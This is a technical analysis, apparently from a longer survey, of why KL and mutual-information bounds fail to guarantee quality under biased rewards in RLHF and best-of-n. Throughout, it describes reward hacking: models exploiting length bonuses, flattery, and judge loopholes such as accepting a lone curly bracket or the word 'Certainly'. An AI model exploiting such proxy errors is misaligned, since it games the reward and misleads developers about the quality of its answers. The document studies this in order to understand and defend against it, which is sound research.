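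*VRM* (2026), which proposes a new kind of reward model, gives a bound of this type on "population preference error", the chance that the model scores the labeler's preferred answer no higher than the rejected one. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) comes closer to the safety argument. It proposes a method against reward hacking, in which a model earns high rewards without doing what its developers want, and proves that the reward model's generalization error is small when its internal representation keeps little information about its input. The method may help for other reasons, but the theorem only compares risk on the training sample with risk on the population. If raters reward length, then length predicts their labels, and because it is a very simple feature, a reward model could compress its input severely and still keep it.

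*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies training with rewards that can be checked automatically. It bounds the gap between the reward on a sample and the reward on the population, splitting the gap into one part due to having few prompts and another due to having few generated answers per prompt. If the check captures everything the developer wants, population reward is true quality and the bound leaves nothing out. The reward in the bound can also differ from the one used in training, so a developer who could measure true quality on the sample could get a guarantee about true quality. Ratings from the same biased raters don't supply that measurement.

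### What a bound on true quality would have to contain

Some learning theory does allow the labels to differ from the target. Wu, Manton and colleagues (2020), in *Information-theoretic analysis for transfer learning*, considered an algorithm that trains on one distribution, D, while its user cares about another, D′. Their version of the bound is

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\left(\frac{I(W;S)}{N}+\mathrm{KL}(D\,\|\,D')\right)}$$

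If the two distributions are the same, this is Xu and Raginsky's bound. If they differ, the new term stays however large N becomes.

To apply this to length bias, suppose a dataset records only whether the longer answer won each comparison. Raters pick the longer answer 70% of the time, and a perfect judge of quality would pick it 50% of the time. The divergence is 0.082 nats, so even with unlimited data the bound never falls below 20.3 percentage points. This is close to the actual gap of 20 points for a rule that always predicts a win for the longer answer, which is wrong 30% of the time by the raters' standard and 50% of the time by the perfect judge's. But computing the floor requires knowing how the perfect judge would choose, and a developer who knew that would have little need for the raters. In the common case where the data include the full answers and the correct label follows from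 them with certainty, a single type of mistake by the raters makes the divergence infinite and the bound useless.

In *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, Tang, Chen and He (2026) separate the errors in RLHF in a similar way. One part of their bound comes from evaluating a policy on a limited number of prompts and answers, and it shrinks as those numbers grow. Another part comes from the difference between the reward model and the reward the developer wants. It depends on the reward model's average squared error on its training distribution, which they point out comparison labels usually don't reveal. Collecting more comparisons can reduce the error that comes from having too few labels, but not errors that the labelers share.

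Papers that prove generalization results for RLHF sometimes include this warning. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√N if the data cover the relevant features well enough. Its impact statement cautions that applying such guarantees without allowing for a misspecified model could lead people to underestimate alignment errors, and that biases in the training data will carry over to the deployed model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* likewise treats reward hacking as separate from how well a reward model fits its data.

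Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, adds a floor on the failure rate that holds even without a consistent bias. He models feedback as a channel with limited capacity to carry information about what people want. Suppose they want one of 1,024 equally likely things, any output that suits one of them is a complete failure for the rest, and the feedback carries at most two bits about which one it is. Identifying the target takes ten bits, so Cao's formula gives a failure rate of at least 1 − (2 + 1)/10, or 70%. He pairs this floor with a PAC-Bayes ceiling, which applies to the true loss only if the loss that the developer observes matches it and the data come from the same mix of targets, an assumption that fails when raters are biased.

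### Treating the raters as a random draw

One could reasonably reply that the user of the theorem decides what counts as a replication. A developer hires one of many possible pools of raters, and another pool might have had different tastes. If a replication includes hiring a new pool, the first pool's peculiar tastes are noise, and the theorem covers them.

This is mathematically correct. Suppose half of all pools add half a point per 100 words and the other half subtract the same amount. Pools that like length give A 7.5 and B 8, so B wins. Pools that like brevity give A 6.5 and B 4, so A wins. Averaged over pools, each answer's score equals its true quality, so step 4 of the safety argument is now true. The choice is also no longer predictable, because it depends on which pool the developer hires, and the mutual information is one bit.

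The winner's overstatement is 2 points with a pool that likes length and −0.5 with a pool that likes brevity, an average of 0.75. Russo and Zou's version of the theorem for estimates with unequal noise gives a ceiling of 1.72 points here, so the guarantee holds on average over the pools that the developer might have hired. But the developer has only one pool, and if it likes length, the 2-point overstatement on this prompt exceeds the ceiling. Using less information doesn't solve this, because a pool can badly overrate even a randomly chosen answer. Xu and Raginsky also bound the average absolute error, and that bound is 1.18σ even when the choice uses no information.

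There is also a price in σ, which now has to include the differences between pools. Suppose pools' biases have a standard deviation of one point and individual ratings within a pool have two points of independent noise, both normally distributed. Best-of-16 then has the following ceilings:

| Ratings per candidate | Number of pools | Noise scale σ | Ceiling on average inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
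| 4 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.33 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.02 | 2.40 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 25 | 0.28 | 0.67 |

Going from 100 to 10,000 ratings in one pool barely changes the ceiling, while spreading 100 ratings over 25 pools cuts it by almost three quarters. Ratings from one pool share that pool's bias, so they aren't independent, and dividing by the square root of the number of ratings, as Russo and Zou do for independent data, would be wrong here. With 10,000 ratings, it would give a ceiling of 0.05 points, about 45 times too low. Tang and colleagues make a parallel point about evaluating a policy, where even unlimited sampled answers per prompt can't make up for too few prompts.

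Choosing pools at random also does not help with a tendency that the pools share, because its average over pools is still part of μ. Suppose instead that half of the pools add a full point per 100 words and the other half add nothing. The pools differ from one another as much as before, but now they favor length by half a point per 100 words on average. B wins 10 to 8 with the first kind of pool, and A wins 7 to 6 with the second. The mutual information is still one bit and the ceiling is still 1.72 points. The winner's score is overstated by 4 points with the first kind of pool and by zero with the second, so the average overstatement over all possible pools is 2 points, which is now above the ceiling. Hiring more pools would not reduce the shared half point per 100 words.

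## How few bits it takes to exploit a systematic bias

A KL budget limits how much bias selection can pick up because a bound based on KL divergence, unlike the mutual-information bound, treats differences in bias between answers as variation. But selecting for a common bias uses very little of the budget. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are long, two bits are enough to make every selected answer long.

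### A limit that does cover bias

Let f be any fixed function of an answer, such as its length or its score. Write 𝔼_ref[f] for its average over the reference policy's answers and 𝔼_π[f] for its average over selected answers. If f is sub-Gaussian with scale σ across the reference policy's answers, then, as Mroueh shows,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[f]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

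The proof follows the same steps as Russo and Zou's theorem, with the Donsker–Varadhan inequality applied to answers instead of ratings. Mroueh takes f to be the reward and concludes that no training algorithm, however good, can raise the average reward by more than this. But f could just as well be the bias b, which by convention averages zero over the reference policy's answers. The bound then becomes

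$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[b]\le\sigma_b\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where σ_b measures how widely the bias varies from answer to answer. So it would be wrong to say that information budgets never limit systematic bias. A KL budget does, provided the bias isn't heavy-tailed, and a budget of zero rules out any increase at all.

Suppose the lengths of the reference policy's answers are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 250 words and a standard deviation of 100, and raters add half a point per 100 words. The bias then has a standard deviation of half a point.

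| KL budget | Largest average shift, in standard deviations | Average length of selected answers | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 250 words | 0 points |
| 0.1 bits | 0.37 | 287 words | 0.19 points |
| 0.5 bits | 0.83 | 333 words | 0.42 points |
| 1 bit | 1.18 | 368 words | 0.59 points |
| 2 bits | 1.67 | 417 words | 0.83 points |
| 4 bits | 2.35 | 485 words | 1.18 points |

With two bits, the average selected answer is longer than 95% of the reference policy's answers.

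A policy can reach these figures exactly, so a better proof couldn't lower them. For a given KL budget, the policy that produces the most bias multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(b/β) and rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A smaller β means a larger departure from the reference policy. If the bias is normally distributed, this shifts its distribution upward without changing the shape. A shift of δ uses δ²/(2σ_b²) nats, and solving for δ gives the bound.

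The limit on bias grows with the square root of the budget, so even a small budget allows a large shift. The first bit allows a shift of 1.18 standard deviations, and the second adds only 0.49. Halving a budget lowers the limit by only 29%, and limiting the shift to a tenth of a standard deviation would require a budget of 0.007 bits.

A policy can stay within a budget of a few bits and still write in a visibly different way. Harris, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability*, interpret KL divergence as a measure of how easily a change can be detected statistically. Their analysis implies that a monitor who knows both the original and the changed policy, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm, needs roughly two answers, on average, to detect a two-bit change. They also trained models with story length as the only reward. A test using the trained model's exact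 probabilities flagged Qwen3-8B after one story on average and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B after about two.

### A bonus for long answers

The arithmetic is simplest when a bias depends on a feature that an answer either has or lacks. Suppose a share p of the reference policy's answers are long, and raters give every long answer the same bonus. Returning only long answers multiplies the probability of each one by 1/p, so the KL divergence from the reference policy is log₂(1/p) bits. That is one bit if half the answers are long and two bits if a quarter are. Further divergence cannot raise the average bonus, because every answer already earns it.

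Best-of-n needs only a few candidates to select a long answer most of the time. If the length bonus outweighs every other difference in score, a long answer wins whenever the model writes at least one, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The last column below gives the KL divergence due to length alone.

| Candidates (n) | Long answers returned, p = 1/2 | Long answers returned, p = 1/4 | KL divergence from length, p = 1/4 |
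|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 75% | 44% | 0.12 bits |
| 4 | 94% | 68% | 0.60 bits |
| 8 | 99.6% | 90% | 1.37 bits |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 1.90 bits |

A weaker bonus has a smaller but still large effect. Suppose the bonus is one point and the rest of the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are long, best-of-16 returns a long answer about 64% of the time.

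Best-of-4 can raise the frequency of any feature by at most 47 percentage points, and best-of-16 by at most 78. These limits follow from Mroueh's formula for total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. The strong length bonus comes close to both limits, raising the frequency of long answers by 43 points with best-of-4 and 74 with best-of-16.

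For a score that runs from zero to a maximum R, Aminian and colleagues give the KL bound as R√(KL/2). With a bonus of two points and a budget of two bits, the bound allows the average bonus to rise by 1.67 points. A quarter of the answers already had the bonus, so the average can only rise from 0.5 to 2, which is 1.5 points and less than the bound allows.

A tighter budget would reduce this bias, but it would restrict good changes just as much. If a quarter of the reference policy's answers are long, a developer would have to cap the budget at 0.21 bits to guarantee that no more than half of the selected answers are long. Even best-of-2, the mildest form of best-of-n selection, can use up to 0.28 bits. If true quality is normally distributed across the reference policy's answers, 0.21 bits could raise average quality by at most 0.54 standard deviations.

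The bits in a KL budget can't be reserved for quality, because the formula for KL divergence contains only the two policies' probabilities. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, make this point about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a verifier (a program or another model) checks each answer and gives it a reward of one or zero. A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits how much the policy changes, but it can't guarantee that wrong answers the verifier accepts become rarer while correct ones don't. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the verifier's feedback can guarantee this. Their argument resembles Afrin and Shihab's swap between quality and bias. If the correct and incorrect answers among those the verifier accepts were swapped, the training record would be the same, but an update that had helped would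 do harm.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments in which a KL penalty failed to prevent reward hacking. Llama-3.1-8B learned from a judge model's scores under penalty weights ranging from zero to 0.1, and the resulting policies all showed similar reward hacking, according to a stronger judge. A heavy enough penalty could have prevented this by keeping the model at its starting point, but then the model wouldn't have learned anything useful either.

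Budgets in practice are often far larger than two bits. OpenAI reported 10 nats for reinforcement learning, which is 14.4 bits. If seven independent features each appeared in a quarter of the reference policy's answers, 14 bits would be enough to put all seven in every answer. If a proxy gave small bonuses for length, confident wording, flattery, bullet points and a few other habits, a policy could exploit all of them within a budget that developers consider normal.

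### When a few bits are enough

A few bits can fully exploit a bias if the bias has a maximum and a common feature is enough to reach it. The length bonus meets both conditions. A preference that keeps growing with length has no maximum, because a longer answer would always score higher. Two bits still exploit much of such a bias, though not all of it. In the normally distributed example, they shift the bias by 1.67 standard deviations, and doubling that shift takes eight bits.

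Selecting for rare features takes more bits, since log₂(1/p) grows as p shrinks, and training may never find them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied judge models that sometimes accept an empty pattern, such as a lone curly bracket or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer to a math problem. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their starting model matched any of the 14 patterns they looked for. Selecting only such answers would take about 13 bits. In control runs without any added examples, training didn't exploit the patterns within 300 steps.

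Lyu and colleagues then made the patterns more common through a short round of fine-tuning in which each pattern replaced between 0.3% and 4% of the examples. Training now exploited at least one pattern in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, but in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Each exploited pattern had earned only 234 to 804 rewards before the exploitation became clear, while a full run contained 76,800 answers. The first pattern exploited was always the one with the highest product of how often the starting model produced it and how often the judge accepted it. The pattern with the highest acceptance rate was exploited first in only 6 of the 12 runs.

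Even a length bias can be hard to exploit if it rewards answers within a certain range, because that is a harder rule to learn than writing more. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems with a checker that accepted any answer within a set length range. In most settings the models didn't learn to hit the range reliably, and the checker accepted fewer than 30% of their wrong answers throughout training. They exploited the bias more when the range was wide or lay around 300, close to the length their answers reached anyway under an accurate checker.

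### Better measurement can make it worse

A natural response to an unreliable proxy is to collect more ratings. To see the effect, suppose a system has 16 candidate answers and returns the one with the highest average rating. The candidates are equally good, so only errors separate their scores. The bias and the noise in a single rating are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one point.

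| Ratings averaged per answer | Noise in the winner's score | Bias in the winner's score | Total overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 1.58 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No limit | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

When a score is the sum of two independent normal errors, each error's average share of the winner's excess is proportional to its variance. With one rating per answer the variances are equal, so half of the winner's 2.5 points comes from noise and half from bias. Averaging 100 ratings cuts the noise variance to a hundredth of what it was, and nearly all of the excess then comes from bias. The noise had given some protection against the bias, because a lucky rating sometimes let a less flattering or shorter answer win.

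The information budget is the same in every row. A developer who checked the system by having new people rate the winner would also be misled. With one rating per answer, the winner's score would drop by an average of 1.25 points in this check. With 100 ratings per answer, it would drop by only 0.02, so the proxy would look almost perfect even though the bias in the chosen answer had risen by 41%.

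Accurate ratings are still useful, because real candidates differ in quality and noise hides those differences too. If quality also varies independently with a standard deviation of one point, going from one rating to 100 raises the winner's average quality from 1.02 to 1.25 points above the reference policy's average, and raises the bias by the same amount.

### A rule learned once

Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, so the system has to search again for a long answer at every prompt. Training can store the preference for length in the model's weights, and the model will then write longer answers to prompts it has never seen, on the first attempt and without any scores. Independent noise contains no preference to store, because a lucky rating on one answer doesn't help predict which answer will be lucky next time.

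Training also separates systematic bias from random noise by averaging. Suppose long answers get an extra half point and each rating has independent noise with a standard deviation of two points. In a single comparison between a long and a short answer, the noise in the difference has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, which easily hides the bonus. Averaged over 5,000 long and 5,000 short answers, that noise shrinks to 0.04 points, and the half-point bonus is more than 12 times as large. The training updates that favor length add up across prompts, while those due to noise mostly cancel.

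In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, Qwen3-1.7B ended training with an accuracy of 82.2% when the checker accepted half of all wrong answers at random, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy reached only 64.3%. Under random acceptance, a wrong answer passes half the time whatever the model learns, but under a rule the model can learn to give wrong answers that pass more often. In another version, the checker accepted wrong answers that were close enough to the right one, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave.

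Reassuring results about noisy rewards often cover only random errors. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) draws new errors each time training returns to a prompt, and cautions that these experiments don't represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slowed learning, while errors that a model could learn to trigger could stall or reverse it. In one study, however, randomly flipping 30% of the rewards made Llama-3.1-8B's training collapse. The evidence also comes from a narrow range of models, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

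Models also tend to quickly learn biases that have a known cause. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a half-point bonus to a judge model's scores whenever an answer had a particular feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings, Qwen3-4B began exploiting the bonus after 68 to 478 training steps. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feature was too rare in the other two settings for the model to discover it in time.

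In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) ran the most direct test of whether training reuses one error across prompts. They trained a very small language model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, with a verifier that accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer, while keeping the number of wrong answers the verifier accepted constant.

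Before training, about 13% of the answers that earned a reward were wrong. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all 64 problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, and the model's accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. The 16% is an average over ten runs that varied widely, and in about half of them the share fell. With a learning rate three times as high, all ten runs amplified the shared error, by 60 percentage points on average, while training still suppressed the separate errors.

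Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's shared weights. Each problem whose verifier accepts a given wrong answer raises that answer's probability on every problem, and each problem whose verifier rejects it lowers that probability. The other 63 problems therefore counteract an error confined to one problem, but not an error they all share. When they gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing an error no longer made a clear difference.

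This is a toy setting. The shared error is one identical string, which Li and colleagues planted in the model beforehand. A preference for longer answers is a looser rule, but it applies to nearly every prompt and few prompts counteract it. Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a verifier that had both kinds of error. One removed the shared wrong answer from every problem and the other removed the separate ones, so both eliminated the same number of errors. After training, the model was more accurate with the shared answer removed than with the separate ones removed, by 8 percentage points at the lower learning rate and 38 at the higher one.

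## What the bound assumes about error under the reference policy

A KL budget limits how much bias selection can add to the reference policy's answers. Whether the result is safe also depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed over those answers to begin with. Let e = c + b be the error that fresh raters of the same kind would repeat. The bound then reads

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\le\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]+\sigma_e\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

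where σₑ is the sub-Gaussian scale of the error across the reference policy's answers. To conclude from this that a small budget makes a proxy safe, a developer has to assume five things:

1. The average error across the reference policy's answers is close to zero.
2. The error varies much less from answer to answer than true quality does.
3. The error has light tails.
4. The features that the proxy overrates are not rare among the reference policy's answers.
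5. The developer checked all of this against true quality, and not against more ratings of the same kind.

The size of the budget has no bearing on whether any of these is true.

### Error that is there before selection

With a budget of zero bits, selection leaves the reference policy unchanged, including any error its answers already have. As Wahi points out, a bound of this kind limits only the error that optimization adds.

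Suppose again that raters add half a point per 100 words. If the reference policy's answers average 250 words, their scores are 1.25 points too high on average. If the developer had first trained the model to imitate answers that these raters liked, and its answers now average 450 words, their scores start out 2.25 points too high. The KL divergence starts at zero in both cases, because it is measured from whichever policy the developer chooses as the reference.

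An offset can't change which candidate wins, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as an estimate of quality, for example to decide whether an answer is good enough to send. And if the extra 200 words are padding, every candidate has them, so choosing among the candidates can't remove the padding.

In one of Wahi's numerical examples, a model has five possible outputs, scored from 0 to 1. One output is worthless but scores 0.9, and the reference policy produces it half the time. Under that policy, the average score is 0.44 too high before any selection. Always returning the worthless output uses one bit and raises the average error to 0.9, so even the strictest budget would leave about half of that error.

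The reference policy can also change. Meta trained Llama 2 on best-of-n outputs, as Aminian and colleagues note, and a developer can repeat this kind of training with the improved model as the new reference policy. The count of bits then restarts from zero each round. In the earlier example of normally distributed lengths, each round that uses two bits on length alone adds 167 words to the average, which goes from 250 words to 750 after three rounds. The developer has recorded six bits, but the divergence from the original policy is 18 bits, because it grows with the square of the shift.

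If the reference policy is poor, a penalty for leaving it keeps the model near poor answers. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) observes that such penalties can work better than plain optimization of a flawed proxy, but they come close to the best achievable true reward only if the reference policy or the proxy is already good enough.

### Spread compared with quality

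The same budget limits gains in both quality and bias, so the result depends on their relative size. Suppose quality and bias vary independently across the reference policy's answers, both are normally distributed, and quality has a standard deviation of one point. Suppose also that a policy uses a budget of two bits to raise the proxy score as far as it can.

| Standard deviation of bias | Gain in quality | Gain in bias | Share of the score gain that is real |
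|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.66 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.49 | 0.37 | 80% |
| 1 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.74 | 2.98 | 20% |

The last column would be the same for any other budget, because changing the budget scales both gains by the same factor. A developer whose proxy is mostly bias therefore can't improve the mixture by using fewer bits.

The relevant spread is among answers to a single prompt, and it can be much smaller than the spread over a whole test set. A strong model may write 16 answers of about equal quality to an easy question. If their quality has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a bias with a standard deviation of 0.5 points accounts for 96% of the gain in score.

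*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a related condition for problems whose answers are either right or wrong. Let the scores of right answers be normally distributed with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers with μ_w and σ_w. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, best-of-n first becomes more accurate as n grows and later less accurate, since more and more of the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right one at roughly

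$$n^{\star}=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and the scores of right answers have a standard deviation of one point. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.2 points, the crossover comes at about 270,000 candidates, more than anyone is likely to sample. If it is 1.5 points, the crossover comes at about 7. A developer who knew only the two averages couldn't tell these cases apart.

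### Heavy tails

An error has a *heavy tail* if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL budget gives no protection in this case. Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed reference distribution, any target M and any ε above zero, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence below ε from the reference. Theorem 2 states that if the tail is light, a limit on KL divergence does limit the mean, which approaches the reference distribution's mean as the divergence approaches zero. A third theorem extends the heavy-tailed result to language models.

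The construction behind Theorem 1 is short. Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of an error above t to m/t, scaling down the probability of everything below t to make room. Every error above t is at least t, so this adds at least about m to the average, however high t is. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{m}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(e>t)}$$

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the whole expression shrinks toward zero as t rises.

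Suppose the error under the reference policy exceeds t points with probability 1/t³. A new policy can add at least 10 points to the average error by making errors above 1,000 points happen 1% of the time, which uses 0.22 bits, or by making errors above 100,000 points happen 0.01% of the time, which uses 0.0035 bits. If the probability were e⁻ᵗ instead, either change would use about 14 bits.

All but one in 10,000 of the second policy's answers could have come from the reference policy, so anyone reading them would find almost nothing unusual. But a reward of 100,000 would stand out to anyone who checked the training log.

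Some tails are heavier than a normal distribution's but still light enough for Theorem 2. For tails that Mroueh calls sub-gamma, the limit on the average increases from σ√(2KL) to σ√(2KL) + a·KL, where a measures how slowly the tail falls. If σ and a are both one point, a budget of two bits allows a rise of 3.1 points instead of 1.7, and a budget of 10 nats allows 14.5 instead of 4.5.

Best-of-n is less exposed to heavy tails than training is, because it can return an extreme answer only if one is among its n samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) considers rewards whose tails fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scale, where θ below 1 allows heavy tails. The average reward under best-of-n then grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), so it can't become arbitrarily large while the KL divergence goes to zero. This result doesn't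 cover an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³, because that tail falls too slowly.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether the scores from two open reward models from 2023 had heavy tails. One model was built on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on Llama's text looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous but consistent with a light tail.

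Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the experiment also included a search for token sequences that Starling would score as highly as possible. The best one scored only about two points higher than Llama's typical text, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. Producing it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of about 13 nats and raised the average reward by about 0.02 points.

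These tests are reassuring about two small models that are now three years old. They also measured the tail of the reward, whereas the bound concerns the tail of the error. Kwa and colleagues regard a light-tailed reward as strong evidence of a light-tailed error, because the tails of quality and error would otherwise have to cancel. But they warn that later sources of reward may have heavy tails. The tail's shape can also differ between prompts, so a test that pools prompts could miss the ones with heavy tails. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) calls the proxy's upper tail a critical and often implicit factor in this kind of selection, and gives each prompt its own tail parameter.

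A developer can rule out heavy-tailed error by bounding the score, as long as true quality is bounded too. If a judge rates answers from 1 to 10 and true quality is on the same scale, the rating can't be off by more than 9 points. But bounding the score creates a new error when the stakes are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose clipped reward would not reflect the size of huge gains and losses. Bounding the score also doesn't remove a bonus for length, because that bonus was already bounded.

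### Rare features

A bounded error can still cause trouble if the answers that trigger it are rare. Suppose 0.1% of the reference policy's answers contain some flaw, such as an invented citation, that makes the proxy score them 10 points too high, and the proxy scores all other answers correctly. The average error is 0.01 points and its standard deviation is 0.32, so the proxy looks excellent.

Returning only flawed answers would take about 10 bits, but a policy needn't go that far. Raising the flaw's frequency from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the average error by 100, to 1.0 points, and the KL divergence is

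$$0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.001}+0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.999}\approx 0.53\text{ bits}$$

That is less than best-of-4 can use. The last column below shows the rise a developer would expect after replacing σₑ in the KL bound with the error's standard deviation.

| Answers with the flaw | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Actual rise in average error | Rise expected from standard deviation and KL |
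|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 bits | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 9.8 | 0.99 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 3.98 bits | 249 | 4.99 | 0.74 |
| 100% | 9.97 bits | 999 | 9.99 | 1.17 |

The theorem is correct here, and its bound holds in every row when σₑ is 2.7, the smallest value that meets the sub-Gaussian condition for this flaw. That is more than eight times the standard deviation, which would be the right value if the error were normally distributed. But a developer has to know about the flaw to know that 2.7 is the right value. An audit of 500 ordinary answers has a 61% chance of containing no flawed answer, and would then show no proxy error. Wahi makes the same point about judge models, that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect a calibration measure and still dominate the optimized policy.

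*Chi-squared divergence* follows this kind of change more closely:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_y\frac{\left(\pi(y)-\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\right)^2}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

The chi-squared divergence equals the average, over the new policy's answers, of the probability ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. A flawed answer that becomes 100 times as likely counts as 99 in the chi-squared average but only 6.6 bits in the KL average. With the same KL divergence of 0.53 bits, a policy could instead raise the share of long answers from 25% to 66%, and the chi-squared divergence would be 0.88, an eleventh of the value for the flaw.

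The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns chi-squared divergence into a limit on error:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[e]\le\mathrm{SD}_{\mathrm{ref}}(e)\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

The chi-squared bound uses the ordinary standard deviation and requires nothing of the tails beyond a finite variance. For the flaw at 10%, it gives 0.316 × √9.81 = 0.99, which is exactly the actual rise. But chi-squared budgets run out quickly. Mroueh's limit on the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is (n−1)²/(2n−1), or roughly n/2. It rises from 7.3 to 31 between best-of-16 and best-of-64, while the KL limit rises only from 2.65 bits to 4.58.

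Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, built a guarantee about true quality on this inequality. They start from the correlation between proxy and true quality across the reference policy's behavior, here written ρ_rq, and require only that it be positive. Let σ_q and σ_r be the standard deviations of true quality and of the proxy score under the reference policy. Then for any policy that produces only answers the reference policy could produce,

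$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[q]}{\sigma_q}\ge\frac{1}{\rho_{rq}}\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]}{\sigma_r}-\sqrt{(1-\rho_{rq}^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}\right)$$

The proof divides both scores by their standard deviations, then subtracts ρ_rq times quality from the proxy. The remainder has variance 1 − ρ_rq² under the reference policy, and Cauchy–Schwarz limits how far its average can move.

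In the flaw example, suppose true quality has a standard deviation of one point and is unrelated to the flaw. The proxy's correlation with quality is then 0.95. Raising the flaw to 10% of answers lifts the average score by 0.94 standard deviations, and the penalty term is also 0.94. The improvement the theorem guarantees is therefore zero, which is correct.

Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge limits to their guarantee. It certifies progress only when the right side is positive, and for any imperfect correlation between the proxy and true quality, they construct cases in which a better policy exists but no policy makes the right side positive. The certified gain is at most 0.72√χ² when the correlation is 0.95, and at most 0.27√χ² when it is 0.5. Applying the guarantee also requires knowing this correlation.

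Which answers the developer checks for error also matters. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) bounds the loss from training on a proxy by the variance of the proxy's error times the largest ratio of the trained model's probability of giving an answer to the developer's probability of sampling it for checking. If the developer checks answers from the reference policy, the variance in the flaw example is 0.1 and the ratio is 100. With a mixture in which 10% of answers are flawed, the variance is 9 and the ratio is close to 1. The bound is about the same, but a developer who checks 30 answers from the mixture has a 96% chance of seeing the flaw.

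### Limits on every answer, and coverage

Some theorems about best-of-n avoid the question of tails and rare features by assuming that the proxy is never off by more than ε on any answer. Mroueh's Proposition 5 has this premise. If the proxy is also sub-Gaussian with scale σ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{BoN}}[q]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[q]\le\sigma\sqrt{2\left(\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}\right)}+2\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}_n$$

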